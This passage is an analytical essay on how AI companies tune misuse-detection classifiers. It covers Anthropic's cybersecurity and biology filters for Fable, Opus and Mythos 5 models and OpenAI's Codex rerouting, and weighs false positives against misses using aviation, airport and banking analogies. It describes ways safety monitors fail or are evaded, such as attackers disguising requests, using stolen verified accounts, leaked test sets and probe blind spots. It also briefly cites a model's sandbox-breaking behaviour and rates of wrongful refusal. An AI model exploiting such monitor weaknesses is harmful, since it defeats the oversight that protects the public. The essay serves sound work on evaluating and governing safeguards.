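| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding bugs that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
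| Benign | Debugging, fixing known bugs, studying for a certificate | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The safety margin overlaps heavily with the low-risk group and extends into the benign one. In practice, moving a criterion means widening or narrowing this margin, which Anthropic can do without changing the list of prohibited uses. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also produces more false positives, mostly for programmers.

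Fable 5 was supposed to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and to help with the rest. This part of the standard therefore permits more as rival models improve, even if Anthropic doesn't change the wording. Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks applies the same reasoning to Log4Shell, a notorious bug that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the bug.

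This looser treatment may be correct, but it makes each company's filter depend on the most permissive capable model on the market, regardless of whether users complain.

### What the August update changed

For the August 7 update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution, or list of rules, to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

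Anthropic's diagram shows the filter's boundary moving to let more requests through, and Constantin (2026) reported the update under the headline *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The update was a loosening only if more dangerous requests got through, but Anthropic published no miss rate for either version.

The 85% figure is also easy to misread because it counts all fallbacks, including correct blocks as well as false positives. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 biology fallbacks and the new one produces 150 on the same traffic, which is an 85% drop. Suppose also that 50 of the original 1,000 were correct blocks. If the new filter still blocks all 50, false positives fell from 950 to 100, or by 89%. If it lets 20 of the 50 through, false positives fell from 950 to 120, or by 87%.

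The figure alone would prove that the filter now misses some requests it used to block correctly if correct blocks made up more than 15% of the old total. For example, if 200 of the original 1,000 fallbacks were correct, a filter that now produces only 150 must let at least 50 of those requests through. A share of 15% or less is plausible for a filter that blocked almost every question about biology, since real misuse is rare. It is less certain if "correct" includes all the legitimate virology that Anthropic meant to keep blocking.

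When a filter starts out this strict, the first large cut in false positives also lets through few additional harmful requests. Suppose engineers change only the criterion of a detector that has d′ = 3 and blocks 90% of harmless biology questions.

| Stage | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 90% | less than 0.01% |
| After an 85% cut | 13.5% | 3% |
| After a further 40% cut | 8% | 5% |
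| After a second 85% cut instead | 2% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, except for the 85% and the 40% (the further fall in biology blocks in November), but the pattern holds for any similar pair of bell curves. The first cut removes most of the false positives and adds a few misses, while an equally large second cut adds several times as many misses. A safety team that remembers how little harm the first revision did could easily underestimate the harm from the next.

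Anthropic defends the whole sequence by saying that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. The theory of one-sided feedback also supports this order.

### Opus 5 and its lighter filter

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between Fable 5's return and the August update. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's. The classifiers let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. They block searches of compiled programs, the form in which most customers receive it, because attackers are more likely to need those searches. They also block break-in tests and the writing of exploits.

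This is a lighter filter on a less dangerous model. Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. It found vulnerabilities about as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at turning them into attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the results of two tests:

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
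| Found a flaw in open-source software (share of trials) | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Took full control of the program (number of targets) | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working exploits for an older version of Firefox (of 250 trials) | 131 | 221 | 245 |

If a miss on Opus 5 does less damage than one on Fable, β rises and the filter should let more through. Comparing the two models' block rates therefore can't show whether there was drift. Opus 5 could still do harm, however, since it wrote a working exploit in more than half of the Firefox trials. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz thought its cybersecurity skills were much closer to those of Mythos 5 than to those of its predecessor. He expected that keeping a model smaller and leaving out cybersecurity training would work only for a while.

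Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days to look for new attacks and false positives, but it did not require this for general access to Opus 5. Misuse that the filter misses is therefore probably harder to detect on Opus 5, which has the lighter filter.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

With Fable 5.1, on September 1, Anthropic loosened its misuse filter in one respect and tightened it in another. It allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities, as on Opus 5, although in July it had still wanted Fable to refuse the hardest of these searches. It also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at attacks. Anthropic reports that the filter still blocked less defensive work than Fable 5's filter had at launch.

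Allowing searches of source code for bugs probably loosens the filter. The argument for allowing them is that defenders usually have their own software's source code and attackers usually don't. But much software is open source, so attackers can read it too. Anthropic would presumably reply that exploiting a bug takes much more than finding it, and that the filter still blocks exploits.

The same document contains the closest thing to a miss rate in the Fable record. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity classifiers on examples from every category of harmful use and measured the share they flagged. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they caught essentially everything. This is good evidence that the fall in false positives did not come from a general collapse of the filter. The test cannot reveal a small decline, because a better filter could not score higher and rare misses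 may not appear in the sample. If a test had 500 examples and no misses, for instance, the true miss rate could still be 0.6%. Attackers also try to make their requests look unlike the known examples.

For its test of vulnerability searches, Anthropic sampled traffic flagged by probes that monitor the model's internal activations, and had a language model grade the samples. The test therefore left out any dangerous requests the probes missed. The filter's first stage is also a probe of this kind, so it could well miss the same requests.

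Anthropic published how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones, with the extra filters switched off. It tested each model in seven languages, once with no instructions and once with the standing instructions used on claude.ai.

| Model and setting | Harmful prompts that got a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no instructions | 3.06% | 0.01% |
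| Fable 5.1, no instructions | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5, website instructions | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, website instructions | 0.47% | 0.34% |

On the website, false refusals fell by about 40% and harmful answers stayed level, as they would with a better detector. Without the instructions, harmful answers rose by about three-quarters, while false refusals were already so rare that they could hardly fall. Judged by the right-hand column alone, Fable 5.1 improved in both settings. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the answers marked harmful discouraged drug use but included too much detail. Even so, these results cover both kinds of error, and a comparison like this is missing for the biology filter.

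Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing across Anthropic's products showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 had kept the August version of the biology filter, biology blocks were by then about 91% below their level at launch. Anthropic considered the safeguards as robust as before. Confirming that would require knowing the share of harmful requests the filters miss, which the reported reductions in blocks don't measure.

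### Who saw the misses

The argument about one-sided complaints depends on hardly any evidence of misses reaching the people who revise the filter, which was only partly true at Anthropic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second detector that the company has run on Fable 5 since June. After each answer, the model receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. Users never see this assessment.

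The method found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed and that no victim, journalist or outside researcher had reported. The team used the method to improve the other classifiers. A safety team that regularly finds and corrects its own misses has much less reason to loosen its filters.

The method's miss rate is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with a stronger classifier, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Flagging 78% at that false-positive rate corresponds to a d′ of about 3.1, close to the value in the running example. But a harmful conversation that both missed would count as harmless, so the true share of harmful conversations flagged could be lower.

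The 30-day limit on stored traffic also makes missed misuse harder to discover. If somebody asked Fable about a pathogen in June and attacked in December, Anthropic would have little to examine unless a detector had flagged the conversation at the time. When a crime takes months to carry out, the company will probably never notice the miss unless it does so within the first month.

### OpenAI's rerouted programmers

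OpenAI had faced the same problem four months before Fable's launch. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. As a precaution, it treated the model as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a full attack. OpenAI rerouted requests to the older GPT-5.2 when its filters flagged them as a high cybersecurity risk.

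The filters also caught some programmers doing ordinary work. A rerouted programmer might notice only that the answers had got worse, so some false positives probably went unreported. OpenAI began refining the classifiers and notifying rerouted users. It also offered them a way round the filter called Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals prove their identity and companies apply for whole teams. Verified users still must not write malware or attack systems without permission. In April, OpenAI extended the programme and gave vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less security work.

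Like Anthropic, OpenAI started with a precaution, sent doubtful requests to a weaker model, annoyed legitimate users and promised to refine the filter. But less is known about OpenAI's changes. Without error rates for the February filter and its successors, we can't tell whether the later versions loosened the criterion or better distinguished misuse from legitimate use.

### What verified access adds

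Anthropic points out that in high-risk cybersecurity work, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and with what authorisation, which a classifier cannot reliably tell from the words. Verifying users provides that information, so the company can use a more lenient criterion for people who are unlikely to be attackers without changing it for everyone else.

Verification changes the base rate in the formula. In the running example, 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the criterion is 1.5. If 2,000 of the requests come from users who could pass an identity check, and harmful requests are ten times rarer among them, the best criterion for this group is 2.27.

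| Policy | False positives among the 2,000 | False positives in total | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion of 1.5 for everybody | 134 | 667 | 0.67 |
| 2.27 for verified users, 1.5 for the rest | 23 | 558 | 0.70 |
| 2.27 for everybody | 23 | 117 | 2.3 |

Using the looser criterion only for verified users cuts their false positives by 83% and raises misses by about 5%, whereas using it for everyone would more than triple misses. The actual benefit could be larger than the table shows, because professionals ask more questions that look dangerous and so get a larger share of the false positives.

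The calculation depends on attackers failing the check. If one of the 10 harmful requests came from a verified account, perhaps a stolen one, misses would rise by 25% instead of 5%. Attackers also have a reason to target verified accounts once they know that the filter is looser there. The check may also be unfair, since a student or an independent researcher in a poor country may find it hard to prove good intentions.

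Anthropic expanded its own schemes during the year. It has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) it invites organisations in both fields to apply for the less restricted Mythos. Any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos through Claude Security, which only scans code and follows up on the bugs it finds.

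Verified access probably also reduces the pressure to loosen the general filter. The most persuasive complaints come from professionals whose work the filter has blocked, and verification lets them do that work. The remaining complaints come mostly from people who get an occasional odd refusal, and they have less reason to push for a change.

### How the four views fare

Anthropic tightened a filter after outsiders exposed a miss, then reduced blocks in August, September and November as users complained. That sequence fits the view that complaints loosen criteria. But Anthropic had promised those reductions on launch day, so complaints could have affected only how fast it made them and what it fixed first. Anthropic was also finding some misses itself. More importantly, if complaints had loosened the criteria, the miss rate should have risen, and the published figures don't show whether it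 did.

The launch and the July classifier give some support to the view that criteria tighten as well as loosen. Neither followed an actual attack. If visible harm keeps filters strict, cybersecurity filters should tighten more readily than biology filters. In July only the cybersecurity filter tightened, but the biology filter was already blocking almost everything and had little room to tighten. In November, contrary to this prediction, cybersecurity blocks fell faster than biology blocks.

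Better detection explains at least part of the decline in false positives. Anthropic rewrote rules, retrained classifiers and added newly discovered misuse to the training data, and the September test found no sign that Fable 5.1's classifiers had stopped catching known kinds of attack. But the same updates also changed what the company meant to block. For example, allowing searches of source code would have reduced blocks even if the classifier had not improved.

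Government policy best explains what happened in July. Anthropic tightened a filter against a bypass that it thought was harmless, because the government would not otherwise have let it sell the model. The record shows the influence of competition less clearly. Anthropic used a blunt filter because it wanted to launch quickly, and its standard for vulnerability searches depends on what rival models can do, but it did not cite a competitor as the reason for any of the later reductions.

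Those reductions may also overstate how much the filter changed. As more professionals move to Mythos through the verification programmes, Fable will receive fewer of the questions that used to trigger false positives, so it will block less even if its filter isn't revised. Anthropic could settle the question for its biology filter by publishing what share of one fixed set of harmful requests the June, August and November versions each flag.

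## How to revise a criterion without losing true detections

A company can safely cut false positives if it first checks that the revised filter still catches the dangerous requests the old one caught. Anthropic checked its August biology update but published no miss rate. A more convincing check has five steps:

1. Collect confirmed dangerous cases from past misuse, paid attackers and experts.
2. Give them to somebody other than the engineers who tune the filter, so that nobody can adjust the filter to fit them.
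3. Run the old and new versions on every case.
4. Read every case that the old version caught and the new one missed.
5. Only then look at how many false positives the change removes, and decide whether to accept it.

Suppose the set contains 300 harmful requests, and engineers raise the running example's criterion from 1.5 to 2.0. The old version misses about 20 of them and the new one about 48. If the engineers had also improved the detector from d′ = 3 to 3.5, the new version would still miss about 20. The test therefore distinguishes raising the criterion alone from raising it and improving the detector, even though the two revisions produce almost the same number of flags.

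Reading the lost cases matters because a revised criterion can catch more cases overall while missing more serious ones. A new version that catches ten more requests for crude malware but no longer catches three about enhancing a pathogen has a higher detection rate and may be far more dangerous.

Engineers who want to release the new version will also be tempted to decide that a lost case was never dangerous, and sometimes they will be right. To reduce this bias, the company can mix the lost cases with cases that both versions caught and give them all to a reviewer who doesn't know which are which.

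### OpenAI's golden set

OpenAI has published a small example of such a comparison. In May 2025 it released codex-1, a coding model trained to refuse requests for malware. According to the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), internal policy experts wrote a "golden set" of test cases, and codex-1 refused 98% of them. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports that its successor, GPT-5-Codex, refused 100%. The test covers the model's own refusals, but versions of a separate classifier can be compared in the same way.

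OpenAI didn't give the number of cases, so a score of 98% could mean 49 out of 50 or 980 out of 1,000. Even a perfect score on 50 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%. A model that refused everything would also have scored 100%, and neither document gives a rate of false refusals for coding requests.

The September document also compares GPT-5-Codex with an earlier model, gpt-5-thinking, on difficult conversations. In the threatening harassment category, the share of acceptable answers fell from 75.5% to 71.9%. OpenAI attributed this and the other declines in the table to noise. If each model had answered a separate sample, noise could plausibly explain the harassment drop with up to about 1,100 conversations per model, but would be an unlikely explanation with more. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5-Codex did better than the older o3 on all of these tests, although its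 table shows GPT-5-Codex scoring slightly lower in one category.

OpenAI reported that a later release, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored lower than the previous version in 8 of 12 categories and higher in 3, and described the two as generally on par. A split like that isn't unusual by chance, but small losses can add up if the company dismisses each one as noise. If five versions in a row each lose two percentage points, the last will be ten points worse than the original. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the original filter as well as with its immediate predecessor.

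### How many cases are enough

If a filter misses none of 300 harmful cases, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For any test with no misses, you can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, apply this rule to false alarms. They tested a fault-detection method on 20 components in a simulator. It raised no false alarms, but they reported an error rate of at most 13.9% rather than zero. Before the final run, they had also fixed their cutoff and the highest error rate they would accept, 20%. If the limit isn't fixed in advance, someone who gets a disappointing result can find a reason to change it.

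Comparing two versions takes more cases. Suppose the old version detects 95% of harmful requests and the new one 90%. The table shows how many cases a company needs for an 80% chance of noticing the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

| How the company compares the versions | Harmful cases needed |
|---|---|
| Each version judges a separate sample | about 434 per version, or 868 in all |
| Both judge the same cases, and the new one loses 8% but gains 3% | about 340 |
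| Both judge the same cases, and the new one loses 5% and gains none | about 160 |

Testing both versions on the same cases helps because an unusually hard request then affects both. The last row describes a change of threshold alone, since a stricter threshold on the same detector catches everything a looser one does. Retraining is more likely to lose some detections while gaining others.

The fewer cases a filter misses, the larger the test needed to detect a doubling of its misses. If a revision lowers the detection rate from 99% to 98%, the filter misses twice as many cases, but a company testing each version on a separate sample would need about 2,300 cases per version to detect the change.

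A company that only asks whether a loss is statistically significant can approve almost any revision by using a small enough test. If a new version loses 3 of 100 cases and gains none, the loss isn't significant, yet the true loss could be as high as 7.6%. It is safer for the company to decide first on the largest loss it will tolerate, then accept the new version only if the upper limit on the loss is below that figure. For a tolerance of 1%, it needs about 300 cases if the new version loses none of them and about 470 if it loses one.

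### Replaying aircraft encounters

Aviation engineers test revisions by simulating whole situations. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects when another aircraft is getting dangerously close and tells the pilots to climb or descend. A false positive sends an airliner into an unnecessary manoeuvre, and a miss can lead to a mid-air collision.

When engineers propose a change to the rules for issuing these instructions, they test it on a large fixed set of encounters. Some are from radar recordings, and many more are from statistical models of how aircraft in those recordings moved. They simulate each encounter without TCAS, with the old rules, and with the new ones.

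Engineers mainly use the risk ratio, which is the number of near-collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision if no aircraft had TCAS. If 100 still do under the old rules and 80 under the new ones, the risk ratio falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Engineers also count the near-collisions that TCAS causes by sending a pilot towards an aircraft that would have passed safely, and the unnecessary instructions it gives in ordinary traffic. They can therefore see how a change meant to reduce nuisance alarms affects collision risk before any airline installs it.

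The set can also include situations that caused a past accident. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller who contradicted it. Engineers later improved the rules for reversing an instruction when one crew does not comply, and could test the new rules on many simulated encounters of that kind.

A misuse team can't copy all of this. In a simulation, engineers know how close the aircraft came, but a misuse team has to judge whether an answer would have helped an attacker. Attackers also try to avoid detection, which aircraft don't do.

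Developers can apply the same idea to dangerous-capability evaluations, using past models as test cases. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). If OpenAI replaces those tests, it can run the new ones on that model and check whether the result is still positive. A few old models are too small a sample for statistics, but the company should have to explain any positive result that the new tests don't reproduce.

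### How test sets go bad

Held-out cases can leak if the filter's training data includes them, or if an engineer sees the cases it missed and fixes exactly those. OpenAI guards against this in its biology evaluations by using some unpublished questions and 350 virology questions that an outside group, SecureBio, wrote and kept separate.

A test set can also leak without anybody reading it. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a filter on the same 300 cases and release the one with the best score. If every version has a true miss rate of 5% and their errors are independent, each will miss 15 cases on average, but the best scorer will miss only about 8 by chance. The company would then publish a miss rate of 2.7% for a filter that is no better than the others. To avoid this, the company can save one set for the final candidate and use others during development.

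Attack styles also change, so a filter can keep catching every jailbreak from 2025 while getting worse at catching the ones people use now. The company therefore has to add new attacks to its test set regularly. If it replaces the whole set, the new score will not be comparable with the old one unless it also runs the old version of the filter on the new cases.

How a company chooses the new cases also matters. OpenAI found that its models had nearly reached the maximum score on its older tests of forbidden content, so it built harder tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Such tests are useful for measuring progress but much less useful for detecting a loosening, because a revision can only lose cases that the old version caught. If a test set contained only cases that the old filter missed, no revision could score worse.

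The hardest problem may be the shortage of real positives. Police and journalists regularly uncover criminals who used AI to write malware, but there are hardly any confirmed attempts to make a biological weapon with a model. Companies fill the gap with cases written by experts or other models. These may be too easy to detect, especially if the same model also wrote the filter's training examples, because the filter will have learned that model's style.

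### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the same shortage of real positives, since screeners almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the system records a miss.

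The idea predates airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and factory inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of the method. It analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of detecting the item in a covert test.

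But the planted images were easier to detect. Screeners found 79% of the real items in covert tests, while their average score on the planted images rose over the years to around 90%. A manager who saw only the planted-image scores would have concluded that screeners missed about one threat in ten rather than one in five.

Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the rise meant that screeners had improved or that they had learned to recognise the images. The rise also made the scores less informative. A rough ranking required 93 planted images per screener in the first six months but 189 in the last six, because most screeners were by then close to the maximum. The airport was replacing at least 10% of the images every year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%.

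In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a sample of planted images. The screeners found that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic setting. For instance, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will get better scores without getting better at finding bombs.

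An AI company could plant harmful requests in its own traffic to test everything around the classifier, such as whether the system stores a flag and a human reviewer acts on it. Reviewers would also see true positives more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. For the classifier itself, this adds little to an ordinary held-out test, because it should give a request the same score in both settings. The company would need to track the planted requests carefully, or a reviewer might report one to the police as a real attack.

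### Looking below the threshold

Planted cases only test for threats that somebody has thought of. To find others, staff have to examine real requests that the filter passed. The table shows how much reading this takes in the running example, where 10 in every 10,000 requests are harmful and the criterion is 1.5.

| Passed requests that staff read | Share of all misses in this group | Requests to read for each miss found |
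|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1.25 to 1.5 | 40% | about 1,450 |
| Scores from 1.0 to 1.5 | 66% | about 2,100 |
| A random sample of all passed requests | 100% | about 14,000 |

To find 20 misses by random sampling, staff would have to read about 280,000 requests. At two minutes each, this would take one person about five years of full-time work. The estimate would still be rough, since finding 20 misses is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 12 to 31. If a reviewer wrongly judged just one harmless request in 1,000 to be harmful, there would also be 14 false alarms for every real miss.

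Reading the requests just below the threshold takes much less work. Banks do this when they monitor transactions for suspicious activity, and call it below-the-line testing. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes how analysts lower the current threshold by a statistically chosen amount and look for suspicious activity there. If they find it, the threshold may be too lenient. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), US examiners test transactions on both sides of the line, and regulators have penalised banks that let the number of available staff determine the results. Somebody outside the bank has to check, because a bank may stop tests that find too much, as U.S. Bank did.

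Below-the-line tests can't find a threat that the detector scores as completely harmless, and a new kind of jailbreak might get such a score. In the running example, a third of the misses score below 1.0, and the share could be much larger if attackers have found a real weakness in the detector.

A company can combine the methods, for example by reading many of the requests just below the threshold, some of those that a second detector picks out, and a very small random sample of the rest. If staff read one in 1,000 of the remaining requests, each miss they find adds about 1,000 to the estimated total. That makes the estimate imprecise, but without the random sample the company would have no estimate for that group. As with apple tasting, the company has to pay for many unnecessary reviews. Users also lose some privacy, because staff read private conversations that nobody had reason to suspect.

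New misses are easiest to find before a filter is loosened. Engineers can run the new version alongside the old one, which still decides what to block, and read the requests on which the two disagree. If the criterion is about to move from 1.5 to 2.0, roughly one in 480 of those requests is harmful. Staff who waited until after the change and sampled all passed requests would have to read about 6,300 for each miss.

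### Rules against backsliding

A company under pressure may skip these tests, so some laws make it harder to loosen a standard than to tighten it. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit that limits what it discharges into rivers and lakes. In 1987 Congress added an anti-backsliding clause, which generally prevents regulators from weakening a limit when they renew or change a permit.

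Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, an Environmental Protection Agency memo, applies the clause to a plant whose limit is based on a regulator's professional judgement. If the agency later publishes a less strict national standard, the plant can't simply switch to it.

A regulator may make an exception and weaken a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if important new information has emerged, or if the original limit was based on a technical mistake. A plant may also get a weaker limit if it installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the original limit. Even then, the new limit must meet the river's water quality standard.

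The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more flexible rule for medical devices that contain AI, because manufacturers expect to update them often. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise future changes in its first application, so it does not have to file a new one for each. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects.

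A plan for a misuse filter could let engineers retrain the classifier at any time, provided the new version lost no more than 1% of the true detections on a held-out set controlled by someone else. A larger loss would need separate approval. The company would therefore have to decide how many misses were acceptable before anyone had complained about a particular block.

### What California and the EU require

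California's SB 53, one of two sets of rules that cover changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term. *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company that fails to follow its own framework.

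The law treats loosening and tightening alike, and the justification doesn't have to include error rates. A company that expects to break its own rule might also avoid the penalty by weakening the rule first. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, since a company would be taking a risk if it called a change a safety improvement when it knew the change was a loosening.

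The EU's rules for the most advanced models come with a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks companies that change a framework to explain how and why in a changelog. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days.

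Companies that follow the Code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable. The Code doesn't list an excess of false positives among its examples of reasons for an early reassessment. But it leaves room for loosening, because it recognises more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety and encourages biology safeguards that don't unduly restrict beneficial medical work.

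Neither set of rules clearly covers the changes that matter most for misuse filters. A company can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without changing the text of its framework, so an update like Anthropic's in August probably wouldn't count as a modification.

Anthropic's own policy goes further in some respects. The board must approve any changes, and Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The company also says it will try not to weaken its safety goals simply because it failed to meet them. For biological and chemical weapons, it plans to keep its classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

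That last promise works like an anti-backsliding clause, and Anthropic could test it by running the original classifiers and the current ones on the same attacks. But a filter could become much better than the original and then lose all of that gain without breaking the promise. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures rather than whether the results were good.

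### When strict rules become permanent

Critics object that anti-backsliding rules make every tightening permanent. A company that sets a bad criterion in a hurry may be unable to loosen it, and the criterion will keep blocking legitimate requests from doctors, biologists and network defenders. The right criterion can also change, for instance when rival models start to offer the same help without a filter.

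Rules against loosening a criterion later can even make the first version weaker. *Antibacksliding*, an article on the Clean Water Act, warns permit holders to examine limits carefully before agreeing to them, because regulators are pressing permit holders to accept some limits that may be impossible to meet. An AI company would be just as careful. If Anthropic had been unable to relax Fable 5's biology filter later, it might well have launched with a looser one.

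A better rule would let a company loosen a criterion only if it had evidence for the change and published both the false positive rate and the miss rate. In the running example, moving the criterion from 1.5 to 2.0 removes about 440 false positives per 10,000 requests and adds about 0.9 misses. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 480 times as bad as a false positive. A company that published both rates could defend the change openly, and its critics could say which part they disputed.

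Tightening a filter shouldn't have to wait for the same evidence as loosening it, because users will soon complain if the filter is too strict. A company could tighten a filter immediately after an attack and test the change afterwards. To keep emergency changes from accumulating, each could expire after, say, 90 days unless the company showed that the change caught enough extra misuse to justify the false positives.

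Someone other than the company should probably hold the test cases. Bowen and colleagues recommend that government AI security institutes get access to models without their safeguards to check companies' claims about dangerous capabilities. An institute could also check filters by running each new version on a secret set of cases and publishing how many it no longer catches. The company then couldn't tune its filter to the set or relabel the cases the filter missed.

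This approach is weakest for biological weapons, where a miss could do the most harm. If a company has only 30 confirmed cases and the new filter catches all of them, the true loss could still be almost 10%. A rule that required proof of a loss below 1% would therefore prevent any loosening, unless the regulator accepted cases written by experts. Those cases might be too easy, as the planted X-ray images were. The regulator would have to choose between a filter that blocks too many biologists and a test that may miss a real drop in detection.
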